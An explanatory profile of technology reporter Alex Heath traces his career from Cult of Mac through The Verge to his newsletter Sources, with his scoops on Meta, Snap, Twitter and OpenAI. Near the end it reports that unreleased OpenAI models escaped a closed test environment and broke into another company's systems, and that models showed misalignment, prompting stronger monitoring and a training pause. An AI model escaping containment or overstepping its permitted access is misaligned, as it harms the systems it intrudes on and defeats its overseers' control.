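# Alex Heath: a technology reporter's career from Business Insider to The Verge and Sources

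## Who is Alex Heath, and how did he start as a reporter?

Alex Heath is an American technology journalist who became known for inside stories about Facebook, now Meta, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. He later turned to covering companies that build AI. He joined the technology site The Verge in 2021 and left in September 2025 to start his own newsletter, Sources. In September 2026 he became a partner at Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests other people's money in young companies in return for shares. He told the reporter behind the venture capital newsletter Newcomer that he would keep running Sources.

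A reporter's beat is the companies or subject they cover continuously. Heath's was first Apple and then, for about a decade, social media. Many of his scoops, stories he published before anyone else, began with a leak. A leak is internal information, such as a memo or a recording of a staff meeting, that someone gives a reporter without the company's permission.

Leaks matter on this beat because the companies disclose so little. Snap is an extreme case. Heath wrote in 2018 for Cheddar, a business news channel, that Snap often told people what they would be working on only after hiring them, and that it kept its own staff uninformed about announcements. A reporter who relies on the press office gets only the account the company chooses to give. A memo to employees is better evidence because its author wrote it for people who had to act on it. It can still mislead, because managers also shade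 the truth to their staff and the leaker chooses which memo to share.

In an interview with the investor Hunter Walk, *I deeply regret not paying more attention to AI as a field* (2026), Heath said that people usually share what they shouldn't because they feel slighted, want to force a change or just like to gossip, and that companies underestimate the gossip. He worries less about a source's motive once he has something he can verify, such as a document or a chat log. He still looks for corroboration, and he assumes the worst intentions when he starts dealing with a new source.

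### Apple news at Cult of Mac

Heath began writing professionally for technology blogs at 15, according to *Cheddar's Alex Heath is the 2018 Birger Award winner* (2018), a notice from SABEW, the American society of business editors and writers. He was 25 at the time, so his first paid posts date from around 2008. He was not the only technology reporter to start young. CJR's *Apple can't hide from a 20-year-old reporter* (2014) profiled Mark Gurman, a University of Michigan student who was then the best-sourced reporter on Apple and sometimes typed his stories in class.

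Heath spent his years covering Apple at Cult of Mac, a news site for the company's followers, where he also co-hosted a show, The CultCast. He wrote quickly, mostly about minor news. One page of his archive, Cult of Mac's *Alex Heath*, lists nineteen posts from about a week in October 2011, including posts on a new Dropbox plan for small businesses, a subwoofer for the Mac and why Steve Jobs's Mercedes never had a license plate. Several relayed other people's reporting, such as an item about a supposed Apple television set that credited Bloomberg and its three unnamed sources.

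He did more of his own reporting as he went on. For a 2014 feature on teenagers who won free tickets to Apple's developer conference, he interviewed some of them, including a 14-year-old who had written a personal finance app. In Cult of Mac's *Apple’s ‘innate fear of BitTorrent’ is reason for no torrenting apps*, he told the story of an app for BitTorrent, a file-sharing technology, which Apple had let into its store and then turned against. The app's developer, Tyler Harrison, gave him the account and the phrase quoted in the headline.

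The most interesting piece from this period is a profile of Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at a Taiwanese securities firm. People who follow Apple had come to treat his forecasts of its products as fact. The profile appeared in June 2015, when MacDailyNews' *Meet Ming-Chi Kuo, Apple soothsayer* (2015) quoted it under Heath's name. Kuo gave no interviews and did not answer Heath's questions, so Heath went through his record instead. Cult of Mac's *Meet Ming-Chi Kuo, the best Apple analyst on the planet* ends with a table of 32 predictions going back to 2011. Heath marked 23 of them correct, three more or less right and two wrong, and left four open. Kuo clearly had contacts among Apple's suppliers, but Heath told readers there was no way of knowing whether he had any inside Apple.

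### Business Insider, 2015 to 2017

Heath moved to Business Insider in New York in 2015. He first covered apps and streaming services for its consumer technology section, Tech Insider, and then took over the beat that defined his next decade. Entrepreneur's *Alex Heath*, a short biography from those years, lists that beat as Facebook, Snapchat and Twitter.

In November 2016 Snap began selling Spectacles, $130 glasses with a built-in camera. Heath's Business Insider article *The untold story of Vergence, the startup focused on 'superpowers'* traced them to Vergence Labs, a Los Angeles company of fewer than ten people. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had quietly bought it in early 2014 for $11 million in cash and $4 million in stock. The purchase was already public because hackers had broken into Sony's email in late 2014, and the head of Sony's film business sat on Snap's board. But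 nobody had told the story of where the product came from. Snap would not let anyone who worked on Spectacles talk, and one of the two founders declined, so Heath went to former employees, early investors and a business adviser. The adviser, who was in a dispute over shares he believed he was owed, provided emails and documents.

Heath pieced together from these people how the founders had set out to build a headset that would lay information over the real world, found that they could not afford it, and settled for glasses that recorded video. The founders had also imagined a three-camera version that could add graphics to what the wearer saw. At the end of 2016, Snap was heading for a stock market listing at an expected value of $25 billion and had begun to describe itself as a camera company. These details were useful because investors had little else from which to guess what it might build.

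Heath's story a few months later about Oculus, Facebook's virtual reality company, is the clearest example of what an internal document can add. Facebook had bought Oculus in 2014 for $2 billion, with a further $1 billion in later payouts, and Mark Zuckerberg was calling virtual reality the next major computing platform. Oculus had set up demonstration stands in 500 Best Buy electronics stores so shoppers could try the headset. On February 8, 2017, Heath reported in Business Insider's *Facebook is closing hundreds of its Oculus VR pop-ups in Best Buys* that about 200 of them were closing. An Oculus spokeswoman confirmed the closures and attributed them to "seasonal changes," but Heath had seen a memo from an outside contractor to the affected workers that gave the reason as "store performance."

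The workers' accounts mostly support the memo. Several told Heath that they often went days without giving a demonstration. They also said that traffic fell sharply after Christmas, which gives some support to the spokeswoman's version, but even during the holidays they had sold a few headsets a week at most. Other outlets quickly picked up the story. Gruber (2017), on the Apple blog Daring Fireball, quoted it and credited Heath, and MIT Technology Review's *Oculus Closes Many In-Store Demo Stations* retold it as a sign that the headsets were hard to sell. At the end of the article, Heath invited anyone who knew more about Facebook's retail plans to contact him by email, Twitter or the messaging app Telegram.

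### Cheddar, 2017 to 2019

Cheddar, a streaming television startup about a year old, hired Heath away from Business Insider in December 2017. According to Axios' *Digital vet Jim Roberts joins Cheddar as EIC*, it had 100 employees, 46 of them in content, most of whom made programs and did not break news. Its managers wanted exclusive stories to set it apart from other live streaming channels, so they created a unit called Cheddar Scoops. Heath was the unit's first hire and started on December 18. In Roush (2017), *Cheddar hires Heath from Business Insider*, the channel's content chief, Peter Gorenstein, called him "the cornerstone of this project" and pointed to his run of exclusives on Snapchat, Facebook and Twitter.

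Within weeks, Heath had a story about leaks at Snap. On January 8, 2018, Snap's general counsel, Michael O'Sullivan, wrote to all employees that anyone who leaked confidential information would lose their job, could be sued and might go to jail. The next day, The Daily Beast published confidential figures on how people used Snapchat's features. Somebody then gave O'Sullivan's memo to Heath, and Cheddar printed it in full. Morris (2018), in *Leaked Snap Memo Says Employees Could Go to Jail*, reported the story in Fortune with some amusement.

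The full text shows that the ban covered informal "off the record" conversations and anything an employee might let slip by accident. Staff whom a reporter contacted had to tell a manager or the press office immediately. O'Sullivan's reason was that Snap was about to report its first annual results as a public company, and inside information could move the price of millions of shares. That is a sound argument for keeping financial results quiet, but a weaker one for a rule that covered everything else. Snap also had other reasons to be irritated, some of them caused by Heath's employer, Cheddar, which had been first to report a round of layoffs and a plan to spread Snapchat content beyond the app.

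His biggest story at Cheddar came that May. Facebook had just announced that David Marcus, the head of its Messenger app and a former president of PayPal, would lead a small team working on blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind currencies such as Bitcoin. Facebook didn't explain what the team would make, either in the announcement or in Zuckerberg's internal post about it. People familiar with the plans told Heath that Facebook was exploring its own currency, a virtual token that its billions of users could use to pay one another. They said the work had begun almost a year earlier with a single employee and would probably take years more. They also said Facebook had no plans for an initial coin offering, a sale of a limited number of tokens to the public.

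Heath based this story on unnamed sources, without a document, although Marcus had told a conference in February that Facebook had no plans to put cryptocurrency into its apps anytime soon. When Fox Business' *Facebook plans to create its own cryptocurrency* followed up, a Facebook spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the report. Facebook announced the currency in 2019 under the name Libra.

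### The Birger award

In the fall of 2018, Heath won the Larry Birger Young Business Journalist contest, which SABEW runs for journalists under 30. Twenty-three people entered, and the other two finalists worked for Bloomberg News and Fortune. The five judges praised his thorough reporting on "notoriously secretive" companies, including Snapchat and Facebook, and his clear writing about businesses that outsiders find hard to follow. They singled out the Vergence story as proof of shoe-leather reporting, and it did rely more on patient interviewing than on any one leak.

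### The Information, 2019 to 2021

The Information, a subscription publication about the technology business, hired Heath in May 2019 to cover Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its editor in chief, Jessica Lessin, explained the hire in a note to staff that Talking Biz News published, mentioning his scoops on Facebook's currency and on AT&T's deal for the advertising company AppNexus. She wrote that she had long been impressed by "his ability to back his reporting with primary documents" and to find sources deep inside some of the most tight-lipped companies. Original memos, charts and messages matter to an editor who sells expensive subscriptions to people in the industry, because many of those readers work at the companies in question and can tell when a secondhand account is wrong.

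That first year he concentrated on the strains inside Facebook. He obtained internal data showing that growth of the main Facebook app had stalled compared with the company's other apps. He also reconstructed a January 2018 meeting of Facebook's top executives, at which Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, congratulated the heads of Instagram on how large their business had become. The executives then discussed whether Instagram, which had grown with Facebook's help, should now send users back to Facebook, and some in the room saw its success as a threat. The Information cited three people for Sandberg's remark and for estimates that Instagram's revenue would exceed $10 billion in 2018, up from $1 billion two years before. Facebook did not publish such figures, so investors had no official figure for how much of the company's growth came from an app it had bought for about $1 billion.

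Heath's story list from early 2020 includes a short item on Instagram making $20 billion in 2019, a better-known figure that Bloomberg reported first. Bloomberg's *Instagram Brings In More Than a Quarter of Facebook Sales* (2020) attributed the figure to people familiar with the matter, and TheWrap's *Instagram Made $20 Billion in 2019* (2020) credited Bloomberg for it.

In a year-end interview that The Information published in 2019, Heath called Zuckerberg's claim that the Iraq War had inspired Facebook's creation "revisionist history." He was also doubtful about Libra, the Facebook currency project he had uncovered the year before. The big payments companies had already withdrawn, and he thought another technology giant was very unlikely to join. He saw a good chance that the currency would never launch, at least in the form Facebook had proposed, and it never did.

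By 2021 he was working from Los Angeles, and his beat had widened to social media and what his staff biography at The Information calls "future tech platforms," chiefly augmented and virtual reality. On February 4 he and his colleague Wayne Ma published details of an unannounced Apple headset. One person with direct knowledge of the device had described it to them, and The Information had seen internal Apple images of a late-stage prototype from the year before. The headset had a curved visor, swappable headbands, eye tracking, 8K displays, and more than a dozen cameras to follow the wearer's hands and show the outside world. MacRumors' *Apple's AR/VR Headset Said to Feature Dual 8K Displays, Eye Tracking* (2021) relayed the details the same day and added that the headset might launch as early as 2022.

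Apple announced the product, the Vision Pro, in June 2023. It had the visor, the changeable bands, the eye tracking and the hand-tracking cameras. Its displays were sharp but well short of 8K, and it launched later than the rumors had suggested. Pictures of a prototype are better evidence of what a company is building than of what it will end up selling, or when.

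## What did he report at The Verge, and how did he come to cover AI?

The Verge, which belongs to Vox Media, hired Heath in May 2021. Roush (2021), in *The Verge hires Heath, Lawler, Keck*, gave his title as senior reporter for platforms, a beat that covered much the same companies as before. By January 2023 he was deputy editor. His coverage moved from Facebook largely to AI during his time there, mostly because the executives he followed had started working on it.

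### Meta and Twitter

On October 19, 2021, Heath reported that Facebook would change its company name the following week. DW's *Facebook plans to change its name, claims report* (2021) relayed the story the next day and attributed it to one source with direct knowledge. Facebook declined to comment, according to the passage that the technology blog Pixel Envy quoted. One unnamed source is thin support for a story of that size, but Heath also reported that Zuckerberg planned to discuss the name at a company conference on October 28 and wanted to signal that the future was the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds, and no longer only social media.

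Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, quickly confirmed the plan with his own sources. In *Why Facebook is rebranding*, he wrote that two people said Zuckerberg had not yet settled on a final name, which may be why Heath had the date and the reason but not the name. Zuckerberg announced "Meta" on October 28.

Heath's best Twitter stories covered the upheaval inside the company after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Within days of the purchase, Heath reported that Twitter would charge $20 a month for a verified badge and that the employees building the feature would lose their jobs if they didn't finish by November 7. Musk cut the price to $8 after users complained, and the service went on sale in November. As with the Apple headset, Heath had accurately reported a plan that later changed. He also wrote a long account of Musk's first months in charge with Newton and Zoë Schiffer,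 which New York magazine put on its cover in January 2023. The Verge was a finalist for general excellence among medium-sized newsrooms at the Online Journalism Awards, and its entry, *The Verge*, cited the site's coverage of the takeover and of turmoil inside Twitter.

Heath's Verge biography says he has been "recognized" by the Livingston Awards, which the University of Michigan's Wallace House (2025) runs for journalists under 35. The biography gives no year, story or category, and "recognized" could mean that he won or was a finalist. The recognition probably came after January 2023, because a career summary The Verge published that month mentions his award from the business editors' society but not the Livingston.

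### Command Line

That summary accompanied the launch of Command Line, a paid weekly newsletter. Ahmed (2023) reprinted the announcement in *The Verge debuts new tech newsletter led by Heath*. The newsletter came out on Thursdays and cost $7 a month or $70 a year, with a group rate of $60 per person for companies that bought at least ten subscriptions. Subscribers got scoops, executive interviews and analysis. Nonsubscribers got occasional previews and the interviews and investigations that Heath still published on the site.

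The Verge pitched the newsletter at "tech leaders who want to be smarter about the industry they work in." In *Introducing Command Line*, Heath wrote that he wanted a more direct connection with readers, room for the story behind the news, and a tone that was "just a tad gossipy." He sent the newsletter from his real work address so readers could reply. That suited a reporter who relies on leaks, since a subscriber inside Meta or Google might become a source, but it also meant he was writing about his own customers.

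An edition from the newsletter's first month included Zuckerberg's warning to Meta's middle managers, office gossip from Twitter, and notes from an advertising conference in Florida that Heath had just attended. Two months later, Meta announced 10,000 layoffs and said it would remove layers of management. In another early edition, Heath argued that mainstream augmented reality glasses were "still far, far away," partly because Meta had decided in 2022 to make its first true pair a kit for developers. In September 2024, Meta showed such a pair, Orion, as a prototype it did not intend to sell.

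Some of Heath's firmest Meta stories came from staff meetings. In June 2023 he reported that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had shown employees at one such meeting an app that Meta was building to compete with Twitter. Heath published images of the app and wrote that its public name might be Threads. Meta released it under that name on July 5. This story was based on a named executive's description of the product to the whole company, while his 2021 report on the name change had relied on one person's word.

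Heath also found news in public court proceedings. In April 2025 he attended the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust trial against Meta in Washington, where lawyers showed internal emails. His posts from the trial included a 2022 message in which Zuckerberg raised the "potentially crazy idea" of wiping every user's list of friends and making them start again. They also included Meta's figures showing that Facebook use rose 20 percent and Instagram use 17 percent while TikTok was briefly offline. Heath explained that the government had left TikTok out of its definition of the market, and that its case would fail if the judge rejected that definition. The judge rejected it in November 2025, and Meta won.

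### The week OpenAI fired Sam Altman

When Command Line launched, Heath named generative AI as one of its subjects, along with headsets and cost cutting at big companies. Generative AI became a much larger part of his work on November 17, 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

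The next day The Verge reported that the board was talking to Altman about coming back. Heath was one of the reporters on the crisis, and his biography lists it among his main stories. Reuters repeated the report that afternoon in Kaur (2023), *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*, citing The Verge, which had cited "multiple people familiar with the matter." One of those people said Altman was ambivalent about returning and would want significant changes to OpenAI's governance. A source close to Altman said the board had agreed in principle to resign, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. OpenAI did not respond to questions, and Microsoft, its largest investor, declined to comment.

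So the story relied entirely on unnamed people, at least one of whom had a stake in it. Anyone who wanted Altman back had reason to make his return sound close, because that put pressure on the board. But Bloomberg's reporters had their own sources, and their account, which Fortune (2023) carried on the Sunday, described an impasse over the board's makeup and role. They named three executives who were pushing for the directors to go, including Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive. Late that night The Verge updated its story to report that the deal had collapsed and that Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, was taking over. Altman was still back in charge within days.

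Much better evidence arrived in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial and the court saw the text messages. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field counted 78 texts between Altman and Murati over 14 hours. Murati's reply to one question, "Sam this is very bad," became an internet joke (Fortune, 2026). Early on Monday, Altman then asked her why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back." Later that morning, she told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning, and he replied, "For real this time?"

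That exchange fits the report that the board had already wavered once. Altman also told Bloomberg, in an interview that Quartz summarized, that he was asked to return almost immediately. The talks clearly took place, but it is less certain whether the directors ever agreed in principle to resign, because nearly all of this evidence comes from Altman or from people working for his return.

The second OpenAI story was a denial of a Reuters report, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published on November 22. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters said that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of the developments that led to the firing. The discovery was a model called Q*, which could solve simple math problems. Some at OpenAI saw it as a step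 toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

The Verge responded with a short post the same night, which Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* quoted under Heath's name. A person familiar with the matter had told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. The Verge had one source and Reuters had two, as Pixel Envy pointed out, but Reuters had not seen the letter.

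The post also included a response from OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton to a Reuters report that Murati had told employees about the letter. Bolton said Murati had told them what the press reports were about and "did not comment on the accuracy of the information." Bolton thus disputed what Murati had confirmed, but did not address whether a letter existed.

A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told another outlet, The Messenger, that the board had received no letter and that they were unsure anyone had written one (AllSides, *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough*, 2023). In March 2024, OpenAI published the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of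 development.

OpenAI's board commissioned that review, so it isn't neutral evidence, but testimony in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, described a pattern of deceit and resistance to oversight. The long document that did reach the board, a 52-page memo from the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was about Altman's conduct. Safety played some part, since some of the alleged dishonesty concerned OpenAI's safety processes. Still, Heath's source was right that a research breakthrough was not the reason, and the evidence also favors the source's account of the letter, though it doesn't settle the question.

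Heath was among the first, if not the first, to question Altman on the record when he interviewed him and Murati as Altman officially returned. According to OODA Loop, a technology news digest, Altman repeatedly declined to explain why he had been fired and said he welcomed an independent review. Asked about Q*, Altman called the report "that unfortunate leak," more or less conceding that the project was real. PC Gamer ran a sarcastic piece about how little he gave away, aimed at his evasions rather than Heath's questions. The published transcript shows that when Altman called it unreasonable to expect an answer so soon, Heath pressed him on why.

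A fairer complaint is that an interview like this can reveal only so much. It named two people, but readers learned very little of what they knew. Murati, sitting beside Altman, her boss, as an ally, told Heath that the week's events had "nothing to do with safety." By some accounts, as the trial later showed, she had supplied much of the material that turned the board against Altman.

### Zuckerberg names AGI as the goal

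Heath's old beat and his new one overlapped two months later, on January 18, 2024, when he published an interview in which Zuckerberg announced that Meta, too, was now trying to build AGI. Heath wrote in the opening, which OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence* reprinted, that Zuckerberg had no timeline for AGI and no exact definition of it. When Heath asked for a definition, Zuckerberg replied, "I don't have a one-sentence, pithy definition." Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) used that answer to show that the industry had not agreed on what AGI meant or how to test for it.

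Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire* explained that Meta had run a research group called FAIR since 2013 and had a separate team that built AI features for its apps. Zuckerberg was combining the two so that research would reach products sooner. He also said that by the end of the year Meta would own more than 340,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry's favorite for training AI models. He thought that this might be more than any other single company had, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence* (2024).

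None of this depended on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg announced the reorganization himself in an Instagram video that day, Fortune (2024) reported, and promised on Threads to share the resulting AI openly and "responsibly." He had chosen to give Heath an early interview, which was clearly useful to him because he was trying to hire researchers, who want to work where there are plenty of chips.

The boast about computing power therefore most needed checking, and it did not hold up well. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 Nvidia chips of that generation in 2024, roughly twice as many as Meta. Zuckerberg's stated goal has held up better. Eighteen months after stating it, he was spending huge sums on a new group named for superintelligence, AI that surpasses people.

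### The contest for researchers

By 2025 OpenAI was moving into social media, and Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. In April Heath and his colleague Kylie Robison reported that OpenAI was building a social network, and in September it released Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated video. The going rate for a sought-after researcher was already more than $1 million when Zuckerberg spoke to Heath in January 2024, according to Improve the News. On June 17, 2025, Altman claimed on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) quoted him adding that "none of our best people" had accepted.

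Nine days later, employees asked Meta's executives about the bonuses at a companywide meeting, and Heath obtained their answers. "Sam is just being dishonest here," said Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI* quotes him at greater length. Bosworth told the staff that the market was hot, but "not that hot." He complained that Altman was implying that everyone got such an offer, when the big money went to a very small number of senior people. He also said that Altman was making counteroffers.

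The leak is strong evidence of what Bosworth said, but much weaker evidence of what Meta paid. Bosworth was speaking to thousands of engineers who had just read that newcomers might get $100 million, so he had good reason to play the figure down. Altman had just as much reason to inflate it, since a rival that has to pay absurd sums looks desperate. In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, Siegler considered several explanations, including exaggeration and details getting distorted as people repeated them, and thought enough facts were public to work out roughly what had happened.

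Later reports suggest each man was partly right, since nine-figure packages did exist, but for a few people and spread over years. In *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, Bort and Temkin (2025) reported for TechCrunch that a researcher who had moved to Meta denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. But Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on large AI models, got a package worth $200 million over several years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites that figure along with reports of offers as high as $300 million over four years and a Meta spokesperson's statement that the press had misrepresented the company's pay.

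Altman's other claim soon looked less accurate. The day after the meeting, Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, whom Gurman and Wagner (2025) named in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*. In a memo quoted in AFP's *Meta's AI talent war raises questions about strategy* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something."

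### Dinner with Altman

Heath's last big OpenAI story at The Verge came from a dinner with the company's executives. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a new model for ChatGPT, and removed the older ones. Many users had grown attached to the warmer manner of one of them, GPT-4o, and after they protested, OpenAI gave it back to paying customers within about a day. A week after the launch, Altman and other executives had dinner in San Francisco with a small group of reporters, including Heath. Platformer, whose writer also went, reported that OpenAI had proposed the evening. In the opening of his story, which OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco* reprinted, Heath said that the reporters could ask questions for hours, that no subject was off limits, and that everything was on the record except what was said over dessert.

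Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," a line that Futurism and many others repeated. OpenAI had already reversed itself in public, so the admission mostly confirmed what users could see. His remarks about money were more newsworthy. He told the reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also thought it was the most important development in a very long time. He expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers, which Roytburg (2025) put in the headline of *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

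The company hosting the reporters chose the guests and the timing, but several reporters were at the table, so there is little doubt about the quotes. The spending forecast looked more credible that November, when Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His view of investors is an opinion, and an unusual one for someone whose company depended on their money.

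## Why did he go independent, and what has he done with Sources?

Heath announced on September 16, 2025, that he was leaving The Verge to start Sources, a newsletter on Substack. Roush (2025) reported the move that day in *Heath departs The Verge, to launch podcast, publication*, along with Heath's plan to host ACCESS, a weekly interview podcast for Vox Media, with brand strategist Ellis Hamburger.

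Heath told Walk that he had wanted to go independent for a few years and that everyone he knew who had done so was glad. Casey Newton, who had left The Verge to start Platformer, had long pushed him to follow. In an interview excerpted in *Tech journalist Heath on striking out on his own* (Roush, 2025), Heath added that he had spent his career covering people who founded companies and thought he might as well try it. He didn't expect a perfect moment, but AI was moving so fast that he felt he couldn't wait.

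Heath found it freeing to cover AI in his own style, but he did not think it had to be covered from outside a newsroom, and he was not complaining about The Verge. In his launch post on Sources, he wrote that individuals in media were becoming more influential than brands and that AI would speed this up. Command Line had already let him test whether readers would pay for a newsletter built around him.

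He launched without outside funding and promised at least two issues a week. Free subscribers would get one of them, while paying subscribers would get everything and could comment and send him direct messages. Heath stayed on as a contributor to The Verge, which would republish one issue a week, so he could still reach some of its readers while building his own audience.

### The business

A year later, Newcomer's *Tech Reporter Alex Heath Turns VC, Joins Sound Ventures* reported that Sources had brought in more than $1 million, largely from sponsors. The figure comes from Heath and is revenue, not profit, but it is still a lot for a publication with one reporter. In *Joining Sound Ventures*, his September 2026 post on Sources about his new job at a venture capital firm, Heath called Sources a "healthy, growing business."

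Most of Sources' income ended up coming from advertisers, which is a little surprising because the launch post had called it "reader-supported" and said that it had to be worth paying for. Heath now tells potential advertisers that thousands of decision-makers in technology, finance, policy and media read the newsletter. He says their employers include Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, all four of which he covers. Free readers now get "occasional" issues instead of one a week.

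The post about his new job carried an advertisement from Constellation, an American electricity producer that sells power to companies running AI data centers. There is no evidence that sponsors have influenced his coverage, but a slump in AI spending would hurt some of the companies that pay him as well as the ones he writes about.

Heath's work on the *ACCESS* podcast was more informal. He told Walk that he wanted it to feel like an entertaining talk show, where he could be less of a reporter "and just hang out more." Vox Media's blurb for *ACCESS* (2025) calls it "a show made by insiders," which was accurate, since Hamburger advises startups. One April 2026 episode, with the chief executive of the design company Canva, covered why so many of Hamburger's clients wanted to disrupt Canva.

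The show was still weekly in mid-June 2026, when Vox Media listed both men as hosts. By early September Heath had started another podcast, also called Sources, with back-to-back interviews of Altman and Zuckerberg. He is its only named host, and Sources lists his company, Heath Media, as the copyright holder. Only paying subscribers could hear the whole Altman episode.

The new podcast seems to have replaced ACCESS, although neither Heath nor Vox Media appears to have announced an end to the old show. Heath's current description of his work mentions only the Sources podcast, and old ACCESS episodes now appear on his site under the name "Sources with Alex Heath." One of them, *Substack's CEO on AI slop, free speech, and taking on YouTube*, is a live interview in which Heath and Hamburger pressed the head of Substack, which hosts Heath's newsletter, about writers leaving the platform.

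### Stories about AI companies

Zuckerberg was the first guest on ACCESS, on September 18, 2025, and paying readers of Sources got a preview the day before. He told Heath that Meta might misspend "a couple of hundred billion dollars" on AI, but that he thought moving too slowly was the bigger risk. Investors already knew that Meta was spending heavily, but Zuckerberg, who controls the company, had now put a figure on the loss he was willing to accept.

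The interview was also useful to Zuckerberg, since Meta had just unveiled new glasses. Some critics object to interviews that benefit executives in this way. In April 2026, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with the journalist Karl Bode discussed Heath as an example of access journalism, in which executives choose reporters they expect to be sympathetic. The criticism applies more to the interview format than to this particular answer, which gave Meta's shareholders something to worry about.

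Heath's next big story, in September 2025, was a leaked internal message in which Altman told OpenAI's staff how much computing power he wanted. Companies measure this by how much electricity their data centers can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had begun the year with about 230 megawatts and expected to end it above 2 gigawatts. Altman's long-term goal was 250 gigawatts by 2033, about eight times the 30 or so gigawatts covered by the $1.4 trillion in commitments he described that fall, which already looked extravagant. The message is good evidence of what Altman wanted, but not that anyone could build or pay for it.

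Heath also reported that OpenAI had paused "adult mode," a planned setting that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had publicly promised the setting for December 2025. The pause was an early sign of a wider retreat from side projects, which Heath later described at length in Time.

He also reported on OpenAI's rivals. Meta was monitoring its employees' work to collect training material for its AI, and in April 2026 he described their anger as a full-on internal revolt, according to a summary of the podcast Morning Brew Daily. In May, shortly before Google's annual developer conference, he reported that its new Gemini model was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Mythos.

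The same month, he interviewed Mike Krieger for an ACCESS episode that Vox Media titled "Anthropic's hunt for the next Claude Code," after Anthropic's successful programming tool. Krieger had co-founded Instagram and now ran Anthropic Labs, so he fit both Heath's old beat and his new one. Heath never dropped the old beat entirely, and at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June he broke the news of a $100 million partnership between Snap and the actor Robert Downey Jr. He had written at the launch of Sources that the best reporting comes from going to events and meeting people.

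### The Time cover story

Heath's most prominent story of the period appeared in Time rather than Sources. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a cover story published on August 26, drew on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. Heath also saw a customer demonstration of Astra, the company's next family of models, in which 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem. eWeek, in *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), and several other outlets retold the story in the following days.

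Altman admitted to Heath that OpenAI had fallen behind. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he said. He named the direction of its products and its pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. The admission about pretraining is more striking because OpenAI had led the industry in it for years.

The missteps had left OpenAI behind Anthropic in revenue, according to Heath's figures. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. Much of Anthropic's lead came from its programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI responded by winding down its video app Sora, a partnership with Disney and its Atlas browser, and by moving people and computing power to its own programming tool, Codex. In July, OpenAI's revenue from businesses passed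 its revenue from consumers for the first time.

The other half of the story was about safety. In July OpenAI had disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI then froze or slowed some of its research, strengthened its monitoring, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

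Heath did not reveal the pause in the cover story. OpenAI had already said it was holding back parts of its work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10. OpenAI published a longer explanation on August 18. The same day, Time ran Heath's news story *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and he also interviewed OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, for Sources. Glaese told him the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," a line quoted in Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026).

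Heath added Altman's account of the decision. According to The Deep View, a newsletter about AI, Altman told him that no single incident prompted it. OpenAI's strongest models had shown "various degrees of misalignment," meaning they did not reliably do what their makers intended, and they were improving faster than the company had expected. Altman said OpenAI had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to these problems. "I think it's a good time to slow down," he said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability*.

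Altman also told Heath that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." The quote deserves some caution because OpenAI had reason to present a delay as a matter of principle. It was behind its main rival and had confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). It also had less choice than the quote implies. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might cross the highest threshold for hacking ability in its own safety rules, which would require it to slow down.

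But eWeek pointed out that slowing down could also hurt OpenAI commercially, and the company accepted that risk. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested stronger safeguards, which is some evidence that the concern was real.

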